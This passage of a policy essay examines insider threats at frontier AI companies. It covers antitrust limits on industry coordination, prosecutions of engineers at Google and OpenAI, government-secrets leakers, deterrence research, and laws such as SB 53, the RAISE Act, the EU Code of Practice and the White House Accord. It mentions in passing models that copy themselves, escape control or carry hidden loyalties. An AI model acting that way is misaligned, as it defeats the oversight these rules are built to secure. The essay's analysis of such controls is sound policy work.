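*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the plan was legally risky.

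Section 1 requires the plaintiffs to show a commitment of some kind, but several executives can agree that slower progress would be wise without promising one another to slow down. Companies may also lobby the government together for rules that restrict competition, and the plaintiffs told AP (2026) that they don't object to that. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, but they would have to find out what the companies discussed during those weeks.

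Still, a weak case can frighten defendants if the class is large. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a jury decides that the slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber has lost $12 a year, so damages total $240 million, or $720 million after trebling, for every year the slowdown lasts. The reports on the case date from September and cover only its filing.

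The case may make companies more cautious about agreeing on insider controls, even though it does not concern such controls. Companies could also respond by saying less in public, and a secret agreement would be of little use to customers who want to know whether the controls exist.

### Whether existing law is enough

Most antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber, America's largest business lobby, quotes seven replies to its question on the subject, and only one was open to an exemption. Several experts wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, and one warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller,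 a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

The opposing view is that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because their lawyers can't be certain it is lawful. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". A Just Security article quotes this testimony in arguing for the new bill, and the two people who wrote it belong to an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. The companies also stand to gain from an exemption, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse for not helping a rival. Even without an exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only ones they had already released.

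Cybersecurity offers some support for the worry. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because of antitrust advice. The agencies announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing, but their statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress passed the 2015 Act less than two years later. Just Security concedes that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, and says its main value was in making the law clear.

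The law probably permits warnings and a sensible access-control standard, but a company's lawyers may still advise against them, because the company bears the whole cost of a lawsuit while its rivals and the public share the benefit of a warning. Government guidance would remove much of this reluctance. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. These letters often take months, which is soon enough for a standard but too late for a warning about an engineer who has just left with the model weights.

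Better guidance would not legalise a blacklist or a boycott, and I doubt it should. Those are the private penalties that would hurt an insider or a reckless company most, but leading AI companies could just as easily use them against a whistleblower or a new competitor.

European law leads to similar results through different rules. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows them if they bring improvements that also benefit consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. The EU's highest court has also sometimes accepted professional bodies' restrictive rules when the rules serve a legitimate public aim, which could make an access-control standard easier to defend. A blacklist would be no safer in Europe. In 2025, the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel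 that included an agreement not to hire each other's staff.

Governments could remove most of the legal risk by requiring the controls by law. Felstead makes this point about pauses, and it applies equally to two-person approval and logging. Companies that each obey a law are not conspiring, even if they all do the same thing.

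## What criminal penalties have done: cases from AI companies and from government secrets

The FBI can arrest an engineer, but AI companies can't lawfully agree never to hire one they all distrust. American prosecutors have brought criminal cases against engineers at two frontier AI companies, Google and OpenAI. Governments have used all their powers to guard their own secrets for much longer, and have sometimes failed disastrously.

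### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential details of the computers that train its AI models. He began copying them in May 2022. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account, which helped him avoid notice. By April 2023 he had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

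Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He told Google about neither the offer nor the company. Tucker (2024), in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, reported that Ding had a colleague scan his badge at the office so he would seem to be at work while he was in China.

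Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded other files while abroad. The indictment says he told a company investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month he downloaded the earlier documents to his own computer. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

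Google detected the theft itself, but 19 months after it began, and only because Ding had promoted his company in public. Google could lock his work laptop but had no right to search his home. FBI agents searched it with a warrant in January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and arrested him in March.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyers had argued he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The Wire China noted that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

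In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Part of the problem was that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, long after most of the copying. The December download would have fitted the charge better, but Chhabria doubted that prosecutors had presented it to the jury as the theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

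The seven theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and a fine that is small for a Google engineer, though sources disagree on the amount. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

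On October 19, the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds (Voice of America, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" (Tang, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

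The sanctions might make other investors ask where a founder got his technology. They would matter little to a buyer of stolen weights who doesn't need American money, such as a foreign intelligence service.

### How long thieves of trade secrets go to prison

Ding's sentence is similar to those courts have given other engineers, though it looks light. The table compares him with four other insiders whose cases appear in the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced* and *Bay Area Man Sentenced*, and the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

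| Insider | What he took | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, an engineer at Broadcom | Trade secrets, for a new employer | 8 months |
| Linwei Ding | Google's designs for AI supercomputers | 12 months less a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Secrets of Google's self-driving cars | 18 months |
| Chenguang Gong | Technology for detecting and tracking missiles | 46 months |
| Peter Williams | Eight hacking tools from an American defence contractor | 87 months |

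The other four pleaded guilty, which usually earns a shorter sentence, yet three of them got longer sentences than Ding. The two longest went to men who took technology with obvious military uses. Ding's sentence for stealing AI secrets was closer to the usual range for commercial theft. Stealing model weights might bring a heavier sentence, especially if a hostile government got them, but no court has yet had such a case.

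A sentence like Ding's would not have deterred the engineer in earlier examples, to whom a thief offered $5 million for a model's weights. For that engineer, ten years in prison was as bad as losing $30 million, so one year might be as bad as losing $3 million. Add a job worth $2 million and about $200,000 in payments to the court and the employer. At a 50 percent chance of punishment, the expected loss is $2.6 million, about half of what the thief is offering. (This leaves out legal fees and the years of waiting for trial, which could be substantial.)

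Private lawsuits don't easily fill the gap. In 2020, Levandowski owed Google $179 million for breaking his employment contract, and he filed for bankruptcy.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The second case so far consists of allegations. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on September 30, 2026. They determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

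OpenAI did most of the investigation itself. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near it nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to be there. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him looking behind the television. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that staff later opened an unattended bag and found his wallet and a similar recorder. OpenAI said that it had used its own models to help trace the device, and that it had seen no sign that he had wrongly accessed weights, source code or customer data. It referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on October 9. The company also dismissed him.

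Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations or trying to, which carries up to five years in prison, but they have not charged him with theft. This makes the case easier to prove, because a jury would not need to decide whether the recorder captured any secrets or who would have received them. Ding's espionage convictions failed on that kind of question.

OpenAI could dismiss him, but it had no power to keep him in the country. He had a flight booked to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after the arrest. Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors' filings, his wife and young son left the day after the arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for. His lawyers responded that he had bought the family's original tickets for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged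 bugging, and that he was weeks from becoming an American citizen.

Alfozan offered to put up almost everything he owned, about $1 million, as security for his return to court. The judge wondered whether the Saudi government would simply repay him if he fled, and kept him in custody. A rival company can likewise weaken deferred pay as a restraint by reimbursing an insider for what they forfeit, but a court can also detain people.

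Prosecutors also say in the filings that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, and that he refused to leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. If the allegations are true, the unvested stock kept him at the company but did not prevent his misconduct, and it may have prolonged his access.

### Four insiders with government secrets

AI companies choose their staff much as other businesses do. Governments investigate people before trusting them with serious secrets, and threaten those who betray that trust with long prison terms. Four well-known cases show how insiders betrayed that trust despite these measures.

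| Insider | First known offence | How the government found out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, atomic bomb physicist | 1941 | Codebreakers identified him from Soviet cables in 1949 | 14 years, of which he served nine |
| Bruce Ivins, army anthrax researcher | 2001, according to the FBI | Genetic tests led investigators to his flask years later | None, because he died before prosecutors charged him |
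| Edward Snowden, intelligence contractor | About 2012 | Newspapers published his documents in June 2013 | None so far, because he lives in Russia |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard technician | 2022 | The documents spread online, and journalists reported them in April 2023 | 15 years |

Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and began spying for the Soviet Union the same year. The British security service had a report of his communism, but the project badly needed physicists. The Americans accepted Britain's word for him and let him into Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. Evidently governments, too, skimp on precautions when they are racing a rival.

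Britain needed Fuchs to confess because it did not want to reveal in court that its allies could read Soviet cables. He confessed, and faced at most 14 years in prison because the Soviet Union had been an ally when he spied. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist whom the cables exposed, refused to confess, and nobody prosecuted him. Neither man spied mainly for money, so a bond of unvested shares would probably have done little to stop them.

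In 2001, anthrax mailed to American politicians and journalists killed five people. The FBI concluded that Ivins, an army scientist, had sent it, though a committee of scientists found in 2011 that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Ivins had told a counsellor in 2000 about a plan to poison someone. According to a panel of experts who reviewed the case, the army had his permission to look at his psychiatric records but failed to do so. He could also work alone in the secure laboratory at night. After the attacks, he helped the FBI analyse the spores, while investigators spent years investigating another scientist, to whom the government eventually paid a settlement of about $5.8 million.

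Snowden maintained computers for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, through private contractors. As an administrator, he could copy files that he had no need to read. A private company, USIS, had carried out his most recent background check. The Justice Department later accused USIS of submitting at least 665,000 checks without completing its quality reviews. Delve's critics allege something similar about its audits. After the leak, the NSA began requiring two people to approve sensitive work by administrators.

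The Air Force gave Teixeira a top-secret clearance even though the police had once refused him a firearms licence over remarks he made at school. In 2022 he began posting classified documents in an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends. His supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop. But the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them deliberately did not report what they knew, and that reporting it could have shortened the leak by months.

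All four had passed the government's checks. Each took roughly a year or more to discover, so Google's 19 months were not unusually slow. OpenAI's two days may be the better comparison, although a recorder behind a television is much easier to find than a copied file. Vetting covers a person only at one time, so it can't replace controls on what that person does afterwards.

### Why the cases understate deterrence

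A list of cases will always make punishment look like a weak deterrent, because it includes only people who committed the offence or are accused of it. An insider who considers copying the weights but decides against it because of Ding's case leaves no record.

We can't tell from the number of convictions whether prison deters almost everyone or almost no one. Suppose that 100 insiders at AI companies would steal something if they faced no risk of prison. If the threat of prison deters 90 of them and the police catch five of the other ten, the public sees five thieves. The public also sees five if the threat deters only ten and the police catch five of the other 90. The same problem applies to private penalties, and people who lose their jobs quietly are even harder to count.

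Deterrence is easier to study in ordinary crime, because researchers can compare crime rates before and after a change in policing or sentencing. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed such studies in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more reliably than the length of the sentence. Lengthening an already long sentence has at best a modest effect. In Florida, for example, punishments become much harsher when offenders turn eighteen, yet one study he discusses found that arrests fell only slightly at that age.

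Nagin's point is specifically about the chance of arrest. He found less evidence that offenders respond to the chance of prison after conviction. He also found stronger evidence that police discourage crime by being visibly present than by catching people afterward.

For AI companies, this favours spending on detection. If Google had stopped Ding's first uploads in 2022, that would probably have deterred more of his colleagues than adding a year to his sentence. A second approver deters theft in the same way as the police officer on the corner, since most people won't try to copy a file while someone is watching.

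But Nagin's studies mostly concern burglars, drug offenders and other ordinary criminals, many of them young men who act on impulse. An engineer who plans a theft for months and has a career to lose may give more weight to the prospect of ten years in prison. The research also doesn't suggest that the penalty could be zero, since an employee who is certain to get caught has little to fear if the only consequence is having to find another well-paid job.

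### What the state can do that a company can't

In both AI cases, the company found the evidence and the state acted on it. The state's most valuable contribution was control over the suspect. FBI agents could enter Ding's home and take his devices, and a judge could hold Alfozan before any verdict. The state does not always use its power to detain people. Chhabria decided that Ding was not a flight risk and left him free between the verdict and sentencing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

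The state can also punish lies. Ding's signed statement to Google's investigator was apparently false, but lying to an employer is not usually a crime. If he had told the same story to an FBI agent, he could have faced up to five years in prison for that alone. A court can order a reluctant witness, such as a colleague who scanned someone else's badge, to testify, and prosecutors can offer immunity in return. A company can dismiss employees who won't talk, but then it can no longer question them.

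Government vetting also has legal force. Applicants for an American security clearance commit a crime if they lie on the form, and investigators can use intelligence files that no employer may see. A 1988 law bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors but exempts the government, though lie detectors are unreliable, so the ban may not weaken companies' vetting much. Most people who work on frontier models don't go through government vetting, because the weights are private property and the government has not classified them.

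All these powers depend on somebody reporting a suspicion. Williams ran the division that made the hacking tools he was selling to a Russian broker, and when the company learned of a leak in 2024, it put him in charge of the internal investigation, according to court documents. The FBI eventually caught him, but he had been stealing since 2022. The American government punished the broker in the first use of the sanctions law that it later applied to Ding's investors, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. Like Williams, a chief executive who misused a company's models could control the internal investigation, and could also decide what the FBI heard.

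### When politics decides the penalty

Prosecutors asked for a 27-month sentence for Levandowski and said that prison would deter others, according to Transport Topics' *Anthony Levandowski Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun his sentence, and the White House named the investor Peter Thiel among the pardon's supporters. Leaders of AI companies have at least as many powerful friends, so they have more reason than an ordinary engineer to discount the threat of prison.

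High rank can lead to a lighter sentence even without a pardon. David Petraeus, a general who became director of the CIA, gave his biographer notebooks containing highly classified information and lied to the FBI about it. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to a minor offence and received two years of probation and a $100,000 fine. Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman when the FBI arrested him, got 15 years in prison. The cases differ in important ways, since Teixeira put hundreds of pages online and Petraeus's biographer published none of the secrets. Even so, it is hard to believe that an airman who had done what Petraeus did would have received so light a sentence.

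Political aims can also influence which charges prosecutors bring. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls economic espionage "the charge of choice" at a time when Washington presents AI theft as a threat to national security. That charge failed in Ding's case. It also applies only to spies, so it would not cover an insider who steals for profit or to gain power at home.

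Winning high office can end a criminal case. In 2023, prosecutors charged Donald Trump with keeping classified documents after his first term and obstructing the government's efforts to recover them. He pleaded not guilty. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, and prosecutors dropped their appeal against him after he won that year's election, because the Justice Department does not prosecute a sitting president. Trump came to power lawfully, and someone who seized it illegally would have even less to fear from prosecutors.

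The people who run the state's secret programmes can themselves need restraining, and heads of state are among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. In March 2013, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, Snowden's documents showed that the agency was collecting their phone records in bulk. Clapper said he had misunderstood the question. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme was illegal. Nobody went to prison for running it, but Snowden still faces charges for revealing it. An engineer who exposed a government's plan to give military AI a secret loyalty could also face charges, because the officials behind the plan might control the prosecution.

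## Laws and proposals that put state power behind private rules

Google and OpenAI found the evidence against their own engineers, and the state made the arrests, though nobody had planned this division of labour. Legislators can create one deliberately by letting a company or a private body write the rules and check compliance while a public authority punishes violations. American stockbrokers have worked under such a system since the 1930s, and the first laws on frontier AI use parts of it.

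### A ladder of penalties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a company won't cooperate. The steps after persuasion are a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation of the licence. If the company knows that the regulator can revoke its licence, it will usually settle while the penalties are still mild. The regulator also needs the intermediate penalties, because one that can only send letters or close the company down won't close it over a missing access log, so the company can ignore the letters.

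Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. The company's own compliance team does most of the checking. If management overrules the team, the head of compliance must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. If a chief executive ordered unmonitored access for an aide, a head of compliance who objected and was overruled would have to report the order or risk prosecution.

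The lighter penalties, like the small first penalties in the villages Ostrom studied, suit a company with incomplete logs better than an engineer who copies the model weights. The penalty for copying weights has to start near the top of the scale.

### How FINRA disciplines stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms and their brokers. Federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

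FINRA can fine people, demand documents and testimony, and bar a broker from working for any member firm, but it can't search a home or imprison anyone. It usually bars people who refuse to answer its questions. The bar is an industry-wide blacklist, which AI companies probably can't create by agreement. FINRA's is lawful because Congress authorised it and a public body reviews it. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to file a form explaining why, and FINRA puts much of this history on a public website.

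That website gives the best available evidence on whether a register of offenders works. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used its records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About half of those with new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Some firms evidently saw the record and hired the person anyway, so whoever runs a register of dismissed AI engineers would probably need the power to bar the worst of them from the industry.

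FINRA's record with leaders is less encouraging. Bernard Madoff, who had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, spent decades running a fraud worth tens of billions of dollars. FINRA and the SEC both missed it, although the SEC had received detailed complaints. Madoff confessed in 2008, when the money was running out.

Courts also limit how much power a private regulator can use alone. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with similar powers would therefore probably need a public agency behind it.

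### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is close to enforced self-regulation. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or alteration by "internal or external parties". It must also cover internal governance and the risks of using models in-house. The company must send the state a summary of any assessment of those in-house risks, normally every three months.

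Unlike Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, the law doesn't require an agency to approve the framework. A company that promises two-person approval and then skips it has broken the law, so companies have a reason to promise only "appropriate access controls," which gives the state little to enforce. The law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, but it doesn't require an outside audit, so the state may never learn that a statement was misleading.

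The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

SB 53 also has two large gaps that insiders could exploit. First, a company must report the theft or alteration of its weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so an engineer could sell the weights to a foreign government without triggering that duty if no one was hurt. Second, the law defines catastrophic risk to cover help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight". If a chief executive personally directed a model to hack a ministry, the attack might not meet that definition because the executive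 would be overseeing it.

The law does more for people who report problems. It protects employees responsible for managing these risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can win only a court order and legal fees under this law. Those remedies would do little for someone who has lost millions of dollars in unvested shares.

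New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53, and it has the same clause about internal and external parties. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and the maximum for later violations from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

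New York's main advantage is its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for the department. Its cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to limit and review administrators' accounts, and the highest-ranking executive has to sign a yearly statement about compliance. A similar rule for AI companies would be a real advance, though it isn't certain that the RAISE Act allows one.

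### The security chapter of the EU Code of Practice

The European Union goes further on insiders. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must define which attackers its security should stop, including insiders. It must also limit and monitor access to unreleased weights and run background checks on people who could read or change them. The chapter counts a model that tries to copy itself as an insider threat too.

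Companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to satisfy the Commission that its security is adequate.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the maximum is about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, and can order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. This gives it a much better series of escalating measures than California has. The Code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and requires an initial report within five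 days.

The AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the European market. It is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that an American company keeps for its own use, which is the kind its leaders would be most likely to misuse.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is the weakest of these schemes in law, though it covers more of the American industry than most. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for four layers of protection:

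1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models, and ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

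The second, third and fourth layers would suit insider controls very well, but the first layer is about models that misbehave. An engineer can copy the weights, or a chief executive can order a break-in, without any model misbehaving. The companies could extend the checks to access logs and executives' accounts, but the published terms don't require them to.

The Accord also creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the Accord's text, turning the steps into law may make sense later.

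On December 3, the administration and the companies set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for each company to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

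The Accord also doesn't specify who may audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Delve affair suggests she is right to worry.

A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that falsely announced an audit would risk legal action, though one that admitted it had missed the deadline would probably face only embarrassment.

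The table compares what the four schemes demand.

| Scheme | Requirement on insiders | Who checks | Maximum legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published plan to protect unreleased weights from them | The Attorney General, mostly after a problem comes to light | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A similar plan | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
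| EU Code and AI Act | Security against insiders, including background checks | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and withdrawal of the model |
| White House Accord | Nothing specific | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board | None |

Every penalty in the last column falls on the company, and none is criminal.

### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would have the state license the bodies that check AI companies. They include Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets and Ball's optional certificates, which come with protection from some lawsuits. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, calls these bodies independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours the approach because it separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard.

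Legislators have begun to give private verifiers a legal role. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that offered fuller protection failed.

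How much verifiers would help with insiders depends on what they examine. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom's staff, describes verification as a crash test of the product, and expressly not as an audit of whether a company kept its word. Such a test could reveal a dangerous model, and perhaps a hidden loyalty, but it wouldn't reveal, for example, that forty people can copy the weights. The FRONTIER Act's audits of risk management seem better suited to finding that kind of problem, provided that they cover security and internal use.

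The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Its essay in AI Frontiers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk.

Supporters can reply that the state controls the licence. Ball's commission would review each private body regularly and could close one that ignored its clients' violations. A company that acted recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection from lawsuits. In an article she co-wrote for Fortune (2026), Hadfield compares verifiers to public companies' auditors, who are also paid by the companies they check.

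The reply depends on the state's ability to notice leniency. Auditors in Gujarat could also lose their licences, yet many reported false readings. A law on verifiers could copy the reforms that worked there by having the regulator assign each verifier and pay it from a common fund. FINRA avoids the problem differently, because a firm unhappy with its examiners can't switch to others. Both solutions give up some of the competition between verifiers that Hadfield and Clark value, but this seems acceptable for insider controls, because two-person approval doesn't need much innovation and a lenient check of it is nearly useless.

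The insurance alternative is much weaker here than for accidents, because insurers usually exclude a policyholder's deliberate acts.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside frontier companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

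Two of these ideas would constrain leaders, including Amodei. Anthropic can withdraw the access it has given METR, but a chief executive couldn't lawfully remove evaluators whom the law had placed in the company. The power to block training could stop a leader's project before it did harm, which no fine can do. The waiting period would also give colleagues and evaluators time to look for a hidden loyalty before one model passed it on to its successor. All of this depends on the evaluators seeing every large training run, because the government can't block a run it doesn't know about.

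Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control of its own regulation and using it for private advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and a regulator that relies on a few companies for expertise may adopt their views. But a revenue threshold like California's would exempt small competitors, and access logs and second approvers cost little compared with training a frontier model. The criticism is stronger against the power to block training, because officials could use it to favour one company over another or to extract favours from both.

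To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations. For AI companies, the group would need security clearance and couldn't publish most of what it saw. It could still tell a court or a legislative committee that the regulator had ignored a warning.

### Which schemes would reach a leader

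Other industries have laws that penalise executives personally. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. The head of an AI company might try to undermine a control on insiders in the same way.

Since 2002, American law has also required the heads of listed companies to certify their accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful. But in 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the law, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

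Hiding a breach can be a crime even if the breach broke no security rule. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had the company pay the hackers $100,000 and hid the theft from the investigators. He was the only person at Uber whom prosecutors charged. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022, and he received three years' probation.

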